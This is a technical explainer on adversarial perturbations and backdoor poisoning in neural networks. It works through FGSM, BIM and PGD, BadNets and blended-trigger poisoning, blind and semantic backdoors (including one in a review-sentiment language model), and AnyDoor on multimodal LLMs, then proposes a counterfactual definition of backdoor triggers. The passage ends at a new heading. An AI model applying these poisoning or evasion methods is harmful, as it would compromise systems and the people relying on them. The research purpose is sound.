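# Adversarial Perturbations and Backdoor Poisoning: How They Relate and How to Tell Them Apart

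## How does each attack work?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a trained machine-learning model err. The attacker finds this change by analysing the model. The changed input is called an adversarial example, and in a photograph the change is often too faint for a person to notice. A backdoor is a hidden response to a trigger, which is a pattern the attacker chooses. A model with a backdoor behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives the attacker's answer when the trigger is present. Attackers usually plant backdoors by poisoning, which means slipping altered examples into the model's training data.

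Research on adversarial examples in neural networks goes back to 2013, and research on backdoors to 2017. Much of the work on both has dealt with image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. The two attacks look alike from the outside because in both, someone gives the model a slightly altered picture and gets back a wrong label. So when a researcher reports that a new backdoor fools the model on 95% of pictures, the researcher may have either planted a new response or found a pattern that would have fooled the model without the backdoor.

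### The classifier, the loss and the gradient

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue brightness, so a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the size in the standard test collection CIFAR-10, is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Image files store each brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers often divide by 255 to get values from 0 to 1. The classifier combines these numbers with its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it (together written θ), to compute a probability for each class, and outputs the class with the highest probability.

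The loss J(θ, x, y) measures how badly a classifier with weights θ does on an input x whose correct label is y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3. Training lowers the loss. The training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is a list of slopes, one per weight. It then changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this many times over the training set.

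The loss also has a gradient with respect to the input, written ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y), with one slope per pixel value. A slope of 2 means that raising that value by a tiny amount h raises the loss by about 2h. Backpropagation, the algorithm also used in training, computes all 3,072 slopes in one pass. Perturbation attacks keep the weights fixed and use these slopes to change the input in ways that increase the loss.

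### Adversarial perturbations

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned the input gradient into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves by the same amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The number ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make to any one value.

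The attacker can ignore the sizes of the slopes because the budget limits each pixel separately. Changing one pixel doesn't reduce how much another can change, so the attacker may as well change every pixel by the full amount allowed. Wong (2022) states in the lecture notes *Adversarial* that, if g is the gradient, v = ε · sign(g) maximizes v · g among all changes v with no entry larger than ε in magnitude. The product v · g is the straight-line estimate of how much the loss will rise.

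Using FGSM with ε = 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate on MNIST's handwritten digits to 99.9% for a simple softmax classifier and 89.4% for a deeper network. This perturbation is large, but MNIST digits stay legible under it because they are nearly pure black and white. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM is designed to be fast, not to find the smallest perturbation that works.

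Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, traded some of that speed for accuracy by repeating FGSM in small steps. Their basic iterative method, BIM, runs like this:

1. Start from the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image (on later rounds this is no longer the original).
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
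4. Clip the result: pull back any value that has strayed more than ε from where it began, or that has left the range from 0 to 255.
5. Go back to step 2 until the chosen number of rounds is up.

In symbols, the update is xₙ₊₁ = Clip{xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₙ, y))}, where Clip replaces each new pixel value x′ with min{255, x + ε, max{0, x − ε, x′}} and x is the original value. With ε = 8, a value that starts at 100 stays between 92 and 108, and one that starts at 3 stays between 0 and 11. Kurakin and colleagues set α = 1 and ran the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε rounds. At ε = 8 that is ten rounds, two more than the minimum required to change a value by 8.

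Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described FGSM and BIM as ways of solving the same optimisation problem, which is to find the allowed change δ that maximises J(θ, x + δ, y). FGSM takes a single step towards the solution. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many, and after each one it projects the image back to the nearest point that the budget allows. When the budget limits each pixel value separately, this projection is exactly BIM's clipping. PGD is more general because it also works with other budgets, such as a limit on the overall Euclidean length of the change, which need a different projection.

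In practice, the name PGD also implies that the attack starts from a random point within the budget, and often that the attacker restarts it several times and keeps the most damaging result. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the guide to a software library of attacks and defences, accordingly describes its BIM as PGD with a per-value budget and no random start.

Starting PGD from different random points helps check whether it gets stuck. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random points around each of a few test images. The runs ended in many different places but at nearly the same loss. This led them to conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they granted that such attacks might miss isolated points with higher loss. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark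 attack.

The formulas so far are for untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model outputs any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label t and changes the input to reduce the loss for t. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the one-step version as x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, t)). Kurakin and colleagues used targeted attacks because ImageNet has so many classes that an untargeted attack may only make the model confuse two breeds of sled dog. They chose as their target the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability. Most backdoors also have a target label, so targeted perturbations are the closer comparison.

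**Budgets.** No attack in this family guarantees an error, and a success rate is hard to interpret without its ε. Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale for CIFAR-10, about 3% of the range. They point out that an attacker who may shift every value by more than half the range can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which people couldn't classify either. Kurakin and colleagues found that with FGSM at ε = 128, the model failed on nearly every picture, but people could no longer recognise the pictures either.

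**Access.** FGSM, BIM and PGD all need the model's gradient, and therefore its weights. Attacks that use the weights are called white-box attacks. An attacker without the weights can train a surrogate model and compute a perturbation on it that may also fool the victim model. Another option is to send the victim model many queries, searching at random for a change that works. Perturbations often transfer from one model to another. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this to networks learning similar weights when trained on the same task, so that a perturbation that fools one tends to fool another. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial versions of a photograph of a washing machine and pointed a phone's image-recognition app at the printouts. The app gave wrong labels, even though they hadn't used its model to make the images.

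The attack works much better, though, when the surrogate closely resembles the target. Mądry and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network that they had hardened by adversarial training, which means training it on adversarial examples with correct labels. It classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Seven steps of PGD with the network's own gradients cut that to 50.0%. Accuracy fell only to 64.2% with gradients from a second network, hardened in the same way but trained independently, and to 86.0% with gradients from an unhardened copy.

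### Backdoor poisoning

In *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the attacker is an outside firm that a customer pays to train a model. The customer tests the model on held-out images and accepts it if it is accurate enough. In the simplest experiment, the firm trains a network to read MNIST digits.

The attacker first chooses a trigger, here one bright pixel in the bottom right corner. Gu and colleagues checked that this corner is dark in every clean image, so that none would set off the backdoor by accident. The attacker then copies a random share of the training images, lights the corner pixel in each copy, and gives the copies false labels, such as "2" for every 7. The model trains on the originals and the copies together, and afterwards it classifies a 7 with that pixel lit as a 2.

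Gu and colleagues did this for all 90 ordered pairs of digits. On clean images, the error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without the backdoor, and in some cases it was lower. On images with the lit pixel, the network gave the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time. In a variant where the trigger makes the network label every digit as the next one up, they found filters in the first layer that respond specifically to the trigger. They also put a backdoor in a road-sign detector, using a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The detector read 90.3% of the marked stop signs as speed limits, and its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector without the backdoor. When they photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it on it, the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with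 95% confidence.

The firm controls the whole training process, and in some of the digit experiments Gu and colleagues had to adjust training settings to make the poisoned data fit. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) studied a much weaker attacker, who can add a few pictures to the victim's training set but knows neither the model nor the rest of the data and leaves the training to the victim.

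One of their triggers is an image k, such as a cartoon or a field of random noise, which the attacker mixes faintly into the whole picture:

x′ = α · k + (1 − α) · x

The blend ratio α sets the strength of the blended pattern. The attacker can use a low value in the poisoned training pictures, which a person might inspect, and a higher one at test time. Chen and colleagues tested this on a face-recognition network with about 600,000 training pictures of 1,283 people. They added 115 faces blended with random noise at α = 0.2, all labeled as one target person. At test time, the network classified 97.43% of faces blended at α = 0.5 as the target. Its accuracy on clean faces was 97.82%, compared with 97.83% for a network trained without the poisoned pictures.

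The 97% figure depends heavily on that test-time strength. At α = 0.2 the rate was 53.74%, and at α = 0.1 it was 1.83%. A blend at α = 0.5 is half noise and can shift a pixel value by up to half its range, far more than FGSM does at ε = 8/255. Using 1,154 blended faces as poison instead of 115 raised the rate at α = 0.2 to 93.15%. Chen and colleagues also blended faces with patterns other than the planted one, and none of those were classified as the target.

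The attacks in *BadNets* and the blended attack both use dirty-label poisoning, in which the altered examples have false labels. A person inspecting them could see a 7 labeled "2" or a stranger's face labeled with the target's name. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters the pictures but leaves the labels correct. This is harder to spot but also harder to carry out, because a correct label makes the model less likely to rely on the trigger. Attackers often compensate by adding gradient-based perturbations. The poisoning rate, which is the share of training examples the attacker has altered, was about 0.02% in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Gu and colleagues tried far higher rates on MNIST and considered 10% low for a successful attack.

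Two numbers summarise how well a backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the backdoored model labels correctly, and the attacker wants it to match that of a model without the backdoor. Attack success rate is the share of inputs carrying the trigger that the model assigns to the target class, but papers differ slightly on which inputs to count. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts all test inputs, while *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) counts only those whose true class is not the target. The second definition is better, because the first can make an attack look more effective than it is. With ten equally common classes and a perfect classifier, a trigger that does nothing has a success rate of zero under the second definition but 10% under the first,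 because a tenth of the inputs already belong to the target class.

### Both attacks on one linear classifier

A classifier simple enough to work through by hand can show why each attack works. This one tells cats from dogs by computing a score s = w · x + b, the weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A positive score means "dog" and a negative score means "cat". The input x has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, and each weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. One picture of a cat scores −0.5, so the classifier labels it correctly.

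The cross-entropy loss for a cat is ln(1 + eˢ), and its gradient with respect to x is w times a positive number. The signs of the gradient are therefore just the signs of the weights. FGSM adds ε to every value with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every value with a negative one, so each of the 3,072 values pushes the score up by 0.01ε. (This ignores values so close to 0 or 1 that they have no room to move.) In total the score rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights:

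8/255 × 3,072 × 0.01 ≈ 0.96

The cat picture now scores −0.5 + 0.96 = +0.46, so the classifier labels it a dog, even though no pixel value has changed by more than about 3% of its range.

The attack is strong because it changes many inputs at once. Goodfellow and colleagues give the general rule that, with n inputs and an average weight of size m, the score shifts by εmn, which grows with n while the change to each pixel stays the same. It matters just as much that every change pushes the score in the same direction. If a coin toss decided whether each value went up or down by ε, most of the changes would cancel and the typical shift would be ε × 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.017, which is some 55 times smaller and far too small to make the model misclassify the cat. For a linear classifier like this one, no change within the budget does more harm than the one FGSM finds. When Goodfellow and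 colleagues tried FGSM on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, an ε of 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

BIM produces the same perturbed image as FGSM here, because the weights, and therefore the signs of the gradient, stay the same as the image changes. With steps of 1/255, each round adds about 0.12 to the score. The classification changes from cat to dog on the fifth round. On the eighth, the perturbation reaches the budget's limit with a score of +0.46, and clipping undoes any further steps.

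In a deep network, the slopes at the input change as the image changes. Such a network stacks layers of units, and a common kind of unit passes on positive values and blocks negative ones. Changing the image switches some units on and others off, and every switch alters the slopes. FGSM computes the slopes once, at the original image, and uses them for the whole distance ε. BIM and PGD recompute the slopes after each small step and can change direction accordingly.

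How much taking several steps helps depends on the size of the perturbation. Mądry and colleagues found that for small budgets the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM finds nearly the same points as PGD. On their hardened CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8, FGSM reduced accuracy to 56.1%, seven steps of PGD to 50.0% and twenty steps to 45.8%. Kurakin and colleagues compared FGSM with BIM on 50,000 ImageNet images. FGSM halved their network's accuracy at the smallest budgets, but increasing ε hardly strengthened the attack until ε passed 32. BIM produced better adversarial images at every ε below 48.

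The backdoor example adds a corner pixel c, with its own weight v, to the inputs of the same cat-and-dog classifier. The score becomes w · x + b + v · c. Training on clean pictures doesn't change v, because the slope of the loss with respect to v contains c as a factor, and c is 0 in every clean picture. If v starts at 0, lighting the corner of the cat picture leaves the score at −0.5.

An attacker adds copies of cat pictures with c = 1 and the label "dog". For a copy that scores −0.5, the loss is ln(1 + e^0.5), about 0.97, and its slope with respect to v is about −0.62, so training raises v to reduce the loss. The poisoned copies also push on the shared weights w, but the same cats without the lit corner, correctly labelled, push the other way. Only a change in v lets the model fit both sets of pictures. If training leaves v at 3, the cat with a lit corner scores −0.5 + 3 = +2.5 and is classified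 as a dog, as is any other cat with a lit corner that used to score above −3.

Clean accuracy cannot reveal any of this, because every clean picture multiplies v by 0. Its score would be the same whether v were 3 or 3,000. Gu and colleagues concluded from their digit reader that a validation set containing only clean images will not catch the attack.

The corner pixel is a simple case of a more general attack. Manoj and Blum consider a linear classifier with more input dimensions than the clean data use. They prove that an attacker can create a backdoor, while keeping error on clean data low, by adding a fixed pattern in an unused dimension to enough training examples and mislabeling them. The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the classifier's complexity and how reliable the attacker wants the backdoor to be, but not on the size of the clean training set, so the poisoning rate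 in a large set can be tiny. If there are enough unused dimensions, the attacker doesn't need to know which ones they are, because a random pattern will fall mostly within them. Manoj and Blum call this spare room memorization capacity. They also show that some learning problems have none, and that no backdoor of this kind can succeed on those problems.

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of poisoned examples to one in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*. Their attacker knows no individual training example, only general facts such as the size of the training set and a bound on the inputs. The poisoned example is a pattern of strength r with the target label. The pattern must be strong enough that fitting it improves the training objective despite the penalty on large weights. When the clean data have no component in the pattern's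 direction, this condition simplifies to r > 1/√C, where C sets how heavily training errors count against that penalty. In that case, the poisoned and clean linear models give identical outputs on every clean input. The drawback is that the trigger used at test time is the poison pattern multiplied by a bound on the model's scores, which can make it far stronger than real pixel values allow.

FGSM changed 3,072 input values slightly and left w and b unchanged. The poisoner changed v before the cat picture arrived, and then needed to alter only one input value, though by its full range. The definitions in *Attacks in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) reflect this difference, using w₀ for the weights of an honestly trained model and w_ε for weights that an attacker has influenced. An adversarial example is an altered input that the model with weights w₀ gets wrong.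 A backdoor attack must produce weights w_ε with which the model gives the right label on the clean input and the attacker's label on the altered one, and its formula does not include w₀.

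## What separates a backdoor from an adversarial perturbation?

The lit corner pixel and the FGSM perturbation are easy to tell apart. The poisoner chose the pattern before training, changed the model and used the same pattern on every cat. The FGSM attacker did not change the model and computed a perturbation for one picture after training. Many published attacks have only some of these properties, so each of the usual criteria has exceptions.

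Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models*, state the usual contrast as two optimisation problems. For each input x separately, the adversarial attacker looks for the smallest δ such that f_θ(x + δ) ≠ f_θ(x), where f_θ(x) is the label that a model with weights θ gives to x. The backdoor attacker looks for new weights θ* and a trigger δ that keep ‖θ* − θ‖ + λ‖δ‖ small, where λ sets how much the size of the trigger matters. Two conditions must hold for every normal input x:

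f_θ*(x) = f_θ(x) and f_θ*(x + δ) ≠ f_θ(x)

Ordinary inputs keep their labels, in other words, and adding the trigger changes them.

### One pattern for all inputs

A single perturbation can work on many pictures. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) computed one faint pattern, v, that makes an unmodified classifier change its label on most pictures. Their algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of training pictures. For each picture whose label v doesn't yet change, it finds the smallest extra change that would alter the label, adds this to v, and brings v back within the size limit. It repeats this process until v changes the labels of enough pictures in the set.

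"Universal Adversarial Perturbations" reports one pattern for each of six networks, computed from 10,000 ImageNet pictures, about ten per class. Each pattern changed pixel values by at most 10 on the 0-to-255 scale. The patterns changed the networks' predicted labels for 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 validation pictures that were not used to compute them. For GoogLeNet, a pattern computed from only 500 pictures, fewer than one per class, fooled the network on more than 30% of the validation set.

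These fooling rates count any change of label, so they aren't attack success rates. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues didn't choose a target label, but they found that GoogLeNet gave most of the altered pictures one of a handful of dominant labels. Other universal attacks do have a target. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, describe adversarial patches, which are patterns confined to one part of the picture, as making an unmodified model give any input the attacker's chosen label. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, call a universal patch a "ghost" backdoor, because it has much the same effect as a trigger but exploits something already present in a clean model.

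Conversely, some backdoors have no fixed pattern. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) planted several kinds of backdoor by altering 5% or 10% of the training pictures and relabelling them as the target class. One kind, WaNet, warps the picture, so the change to each pixel depends on the picture's content. Another, Input-Aware, uses a trigger that varies from picture to picture. Both are otherwise ordinary dirty-label backdoors.

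Universality can't separate backdoors from adversarial perturbations if it requires only a single rule, which may change each input differently, instead of a single pattern. WaNet would meet this requirement because it applies the same kind of warp to every picture. PGD, an ordinary perturbation attack, would also meet it because it alters every picture by following the gradient.

### When the attacker acts, and on what

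The timing of an attack usually shows whether it is a backdoor or an adversarial perturbation. Gao and colleagues place adversarial examples and universal patches after deployment. They find backdoor attacks at nearly every stage of a model's lifecycle, and sort them by whether the attacker gets in through the training code, an outside firm that does the training, a pretrained model that the victim reuses, data collection, training shared among several parties, or the deployed model itself. Timing doesn't distinguish the two in that last case, because an attacker who alters a deployed model's weights acts at the same stage as one who runs PGD against it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov mention attacks of this kind, in which malicious code runs alongside the model and rewrites its weights while it is answering queries.

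Asking whether the attacker changed the model gives the right answer in that case, but "changed" has to cover more than poisoning the data. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's own attack tampers with the code that computes the loss and leaves the training set clean. Whenever the victim trains a model, this code makes altered copies of some training inputs in memory, gives them the attacker's labels, and computes a backdoor loss on them. It then returns a weighted sum of the ordinary and backdoor losses, adjusting the weighting during training so that the model learns both tasks. They call the attack blind because the attacker never sees the data, the training or the finished model.

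*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that adds a small module to a trained network without changing its existing weights. The attacker has still changed the system that produces the answers, so it makes sense to count this as a backdoor.

The name "test-time backdoor" is more confusing. Lu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, use it for AnyDoor, an attack on models that take a picture and text together. The attacker adds one universal perturbation to the pictures, and the harmful output appears when the text contains a trigger prompt. Lu and colleagues point out that this separates setting up the attack from activating it, as a backdoor does. The attacker can even switch to a different trigger prompt or harmful output by changing the perturbation. But the attack doesn't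 change the training data or the model, so the model behaves as it did before on any picture without the perturbation.

### Choosing a trigger and finding one

Gao and colleagues distinguish backdoor triggers from universal perturbations by where the pattern comes from. A trigger is arbitrary, so the attacker can choose a yellow square or a pair of glasses and train the model to respond to it. A universal perturbation depends on the model, so the attacker must use whatever pattern a search finds. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov base their distinction on features, which are properties of an input that a model uses as evidence for a class. To make an adversarial example, an attacker analyses the model to find such a feature, whereas a backdoor attacker introduces one during training.

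This explains much of how the attacks differ in practice, but some attackers do both. In a 2018 attack that Goldblum and colleagues describe, the attacker starts with a trained model, picks a region of the input, and finds neurons (the network's internal units) that are sensitive to changes there. The attacker then creates a trigger meant to activate those neurons, adds it to artificially generated data, and retrains a few layers so that the model gives the target label. The attacker finds the trigger by analysing a finished model, as with a perturbation, and then strengthens the model's response to it. Such a trigger may already have worked to some degree before the retraining.

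A backdoor may also require no change to the input. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov put one in a language model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. During training, their code replaced a random part of some reviews with "Ed Wood", the name of a famously bad director, and labeled the results positive. The model then classified 98% of reviews containing the name as positive, while its accuracy on the ordinary task fell only from 91.4% to 91.3%. Anyone who writes a scathing review that mentions Ed Wood sets off the backdoor without knowing it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call this a semantic backdoor because its trigger occurs naturally in inputs.

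A perturbation attack on the same task can look almost identical. Wallace and colleagues introduced "universal adversarial triggers" in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019). These short phrases push a model towards a chosen output whatever text they accompany. A single word in front of a negative review can make a sentiment model classify it as positive, according to *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026). The attacker finds the word by repeatedly updating a candidate using the gradient of the loss. For longer phrases, the search updates each word separately and tends to produce nonsense.

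In both attacks, a word appears in a negative review and the model answers "positive". Wallace and colleagues call their word a trigger, although they planted no backdoor. An observer couldn't tell from the review and the answer alone which attack had taken place, and would need to know how a model without the Ed Wood training responds to the name.

### Are backdoors just weaker universal perturbations?

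If universal perturbations work on unmodified models, it's fair to ask why anyone would bother to plant a backdoor. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov press this point against backdoors whose trigger is a pattern of pixels, which were the main kind in earlier research. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A pixel-pattern backdoor makes the model give the attacker's label to any picture that carries the pattern.
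2. A universal perturbation or an adversarial patch has the same effect.
3. The perturbation requires only access to an unmodified model, either to its weights or to its answers.
4. The backdoor requires the attacker to change the model and then also to change the input at test time.
5. An attack that demands more of the attacker for the same effect is the weaker attack.

They conclude that these backdoors are weaker versions of universal perturbations, and remark that the backdoor literature mostly fails to acknowledge the connection.

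Gao and colleagues state that backdoor triggers usually have a much higher success rate than adversarial perturbations, especially when the attacker wants a particular label. The results in the two original papers fit this, though they don't allow an exact comparison. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' perturbations changed the label to any other label on 77.8% to 93.7% of pictures. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's backdoored ImageNet models classified 99% of pictures with the trigger as "hen", a label the researchers had picked at random.

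A backdoor demands strictly more of the attacker than a universal perturbation does if the attacker controls training, but this isn't true of data poisoners in general. An attacker may be able to add training data without being able to examine the model, or the reverse. The firm in *BadNets* trains the model and can inspect it, so it could compute a universal perturbation instead of poisoning the training data. Chen and colleagues' attacker contributes 115 faces to a training set and never sees the model, so that attacker could only compute a universal perturbation on a surrogate and hope that it transferred. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried perturbations from one network on the five others, the fooling rate ranged from 39.2% to 74.0%, again counting any wrong label.

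Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov themselves limit the argument to pixel patterns and list several things that backdoors can do and universal perturbations can't, or can do only at great cost:

- **Size.** They planted a backdoor in an ImageNet model with a single pixel as the trigger.
- **Access at test time.** A semantic backdoor goes off on unaltered inputs, so the attacker doesn't need to reach them.
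- **Behaviour.** A backdoor can switch the model to another task. One of their models reads two-digit numbers, but with one trigger it adds the digits, so that 73 becomes 10, and with another it multiplies them, giving 21. A second model counts the faces in a photograph until a special pixel is turned off, and then it identifies which of four people is present, with 62% accuracy. Perturbations can make a model do a different task too, but in the example they cite, the perturbation covers almost 90% of the image.

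Their comparison also separates data poisoning from trojaning, their word for attacks in which the attacker controls training and can inspect or directly modify the model:

| | Adversarial examples, one per input | Universal perturbations | Backdoors by data poisoning | Backdoors by trojaning | Blind backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's access | Query the model (none needed if untargeted) | Query the model | Change data | Change model | Change code |
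| Attack modifies the model | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Must reach inputs at test time | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not always |
| One small pattern for all inputs | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Complex behaviour | Limited | No | No | No | Yes |
| Known defences | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

"Small" here has to mean covering few pixels, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' perturbations are faint but spread over the whole picture. Some of the advantages in the last column also come more from the choice of trigger and task than from the poisoned code. A poisoner could instead put reviews that mention Ed Wood into a training set. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also acknowledge two other attacks that needed no change at test time, an earlier one they developed with colleagues and a concurrent one by another group. The entry on defences describes the situation in 2020.

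Goldblum and colleagues compare the same two attacks and say the key difference is that a trigger is "input- and model-agnostic". The attacker can put it on any input, and it will work on any model trained on the poisoned data. They grant that some perturbations also work on many inputs and transfer between models, but consider these less effective than backdoors.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov compare what the attacker needs, while Goldblum and colleagues compare how widely a single pattern works, so the two views are compatible. But how widely a pattern works is a weak basis for a definition, because Input-Aware triggers aren't input-agnostic and a difference in effectiveness is a matter of degree. "Any model" also means something different for each attack. A trigger works across models because they all learned from the same poisoned data, and it has no special effect on a model trained on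 something else. A universal perturbation can transfer to a model even if the attacker never interfered with its training.

### A definition that compares two models

The exceptions so far suggest that a definition should rest on why the altered input works. Several published definitions leave this out. Abad and colleagues define a trigger for a model f and a target label as a function π that turns one picture into another and meets two conditions:

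- the distance between π(x) and x is at most a small number ε₁;
- the model gives π(x) the target label with probability at least 1 − ε₂, where ε₂ is also small.

The definition doesn't depend on how f was trained. Suppose f is a clean model and v is a universal perturbation that sends nearly every picture to the target label. Then π(x) = x + v meets both conditions, so v counts as a trigger. Targeted PGD also meets them if it succeeds often enough, with π(x) being the picture that PGD returns for x. In addition to using the definition, Abad and colleagues tested their planted triggers on clean models and found success rates near chance, about 10% on CIFAR-10.

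The formula from Jin and colleagues has the same gap. If the attacker doesn't change the weights, so that θ* = θ, ordinary inputs automatically keep their labels, and the only remaining condition is that x + δ gets a different label from x. A perturbation that fools the clean model on every input would satisfy the formula. Wu and colleagues' definition, which leaves out the honestly trained weights w₀, doesn't exclude this case either.

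Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe pixel-pattern backdoors by comparing the backdoored model with a normal one. Both models label clean inputs correctly. When the trigger is added, the normal model still gives the correct label, but the backdoored model gives the attacker's label. A universal perturbation that fools a clean model fails this test, because the normal model mislabels the altered image. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's broader definition drops the comparison and counts a model as backdoored if it performs an extra task chosen by an attacker.

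The condition is counterfactual because it depends on what the trigger would do to a model without the backdoor. The strict version requires the trigger to have no effect on that model. A more useful version allows for degrees: **a trigger belongs to a backdoor if it works because of the planting and would work less well without it.** If S(θ*) is the attack success rate on the backdoored model and S(θ) is the rate for the same altered inputs on a model without the planting, the planting accounts for S(θ*) − S(θ) of the success rate.

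The two versions agree for three of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's ImageNet triggers: a pattern of nine pixels, a single pixel and a toy placed in the scene. The models gave the attacker's label 0% of the time before the backdoor was planted and 99% of the time afterwards.

The Ed Wood figure went from 53% to 98%, but the initial 53% may not be due to the trigger. Some reviews are positive anyway, and if about half of the test reviews were, a name with no effect would score about 50%. The number-reading model is a clearer example. Before the planting, it already gave the "sum of the digits" on 10% of inputs with the trigger, because it writes 4 as 04, and for the ten numbers from 00 to 09 the sum is the number itself. Manoj and Blum's method leaves out inputs whose correct answer is already the one the attacker wants, so it doesn't credit the trigger with such matches.

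In the cat-and-dog classifier, a trigger can work on some cats even without poisoning. Suppose a few dog pictures in the clean training data happen to have a lit corner, so training gives the corner a weight v of 1 instead of 0. Lighting the corner now makes the model classify any cat that scores above −1 as a dog. Poisoning raises v to 3 and leaves the other weights alone, so the trigger now works on any cat that scores above −3. Take 100 cats, with 30 scoring between −1 and 0, 65 between −3 and −1, and 5 below −3. The trigger succeeds on 30% of them in the clean model and 95% in the poisoned one.

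The strict version seems wrong here because it excludes this pattern as a backdoor trigger for changing the clean model's answer on 30 cats, even though the poisoning clearly did something. Under the graded version, 65 percentage points of the success rate come from the planting and the other 30 from the clean model. If clean training had left v at 2.9, the success rate after poisoning would look just as impressive, but the planting would have contributed almost nothing.

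The meaning of "without the planting" depends on how the attacker got in. For poisoned data, it means the same training without the poison, and for poisoned code, the same training with unpoisoned code. For edited weights or an added module, it means the model before the change. In every case, the planting must be a change to the model or the system around it that stays in place from one input to the next. This requirement makes AnyDoor a universal perturbation whose effect depends on the accompanying text. It would otherwise count as a backdoor, because its trigger prompt works only when the picture has been perturbed. WaNet, Input-Aware triggers and semantic backdoors can all meet the definition. So can an alternative trigger, a pattern unlike the planted one that activates the same backdoor, even though nobody chose it in advance.

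### Where NIST draws the line

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems that aims to standardise these terms. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the 2025 edition by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, classifies attacks mainly by the stage at which they happen and by what the attacker can control. It lists universal perturbations under evasion attacks, which alter inputs to a trained model, and backdoors under poisoning attacks, which happen during training.

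According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. This fits the lit corner pixel, but not all the backdoors in their own taxonomy. They say an attacker can also mount a backdoor by controlling the source code, and they include architectural backdoors, in which the attacker modifies the model's structure. The Ed Wood backdoor also requires no control of test data. The term "functional attack" covers both perturbations and backdoors. Their glossary defines it as an attack optimised for a set of data instead of for each data point, and they use it for universal perturbations and for backdoor triggers that spread across the whole image or change with the input.

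The glossary comes closer to the counterfactual definition. It defines a backdoor pattern as a change to an input that triggers the attacker's chosen behaviour in a model that has undergone a backdoor poisoning attack. A universal perturbation of a clean model is therefore not a backdoor pattern. But the definition requires only that the model was poisoned, not that the pattern works because of the poisoning. If someone poisoned a model with a yellow square, then computed an unrelated universal perturbation that would have fooled the clean model just as often, the definition would cover both.

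## How are gradient-based perturbations used to plant backdoors?

An attacker can use a perturbation to plant a backdoor, most commonly in clean-label poisoning. The perturbation can either hide the real features of a training image, so that the model has to learn a separate trigger, or be the trigger itself.

How the attacker uses the perturbation affects how to interpret the attack's success rate. If the perturbation only hides features in the training images, the attacker adds just the trigger when testing the finished model. But if the trigger is itself a perturbation, some of the measured success may not be due to poisoning, because the same pattern might have fooled the model without it.

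### Hiding a picture's real features

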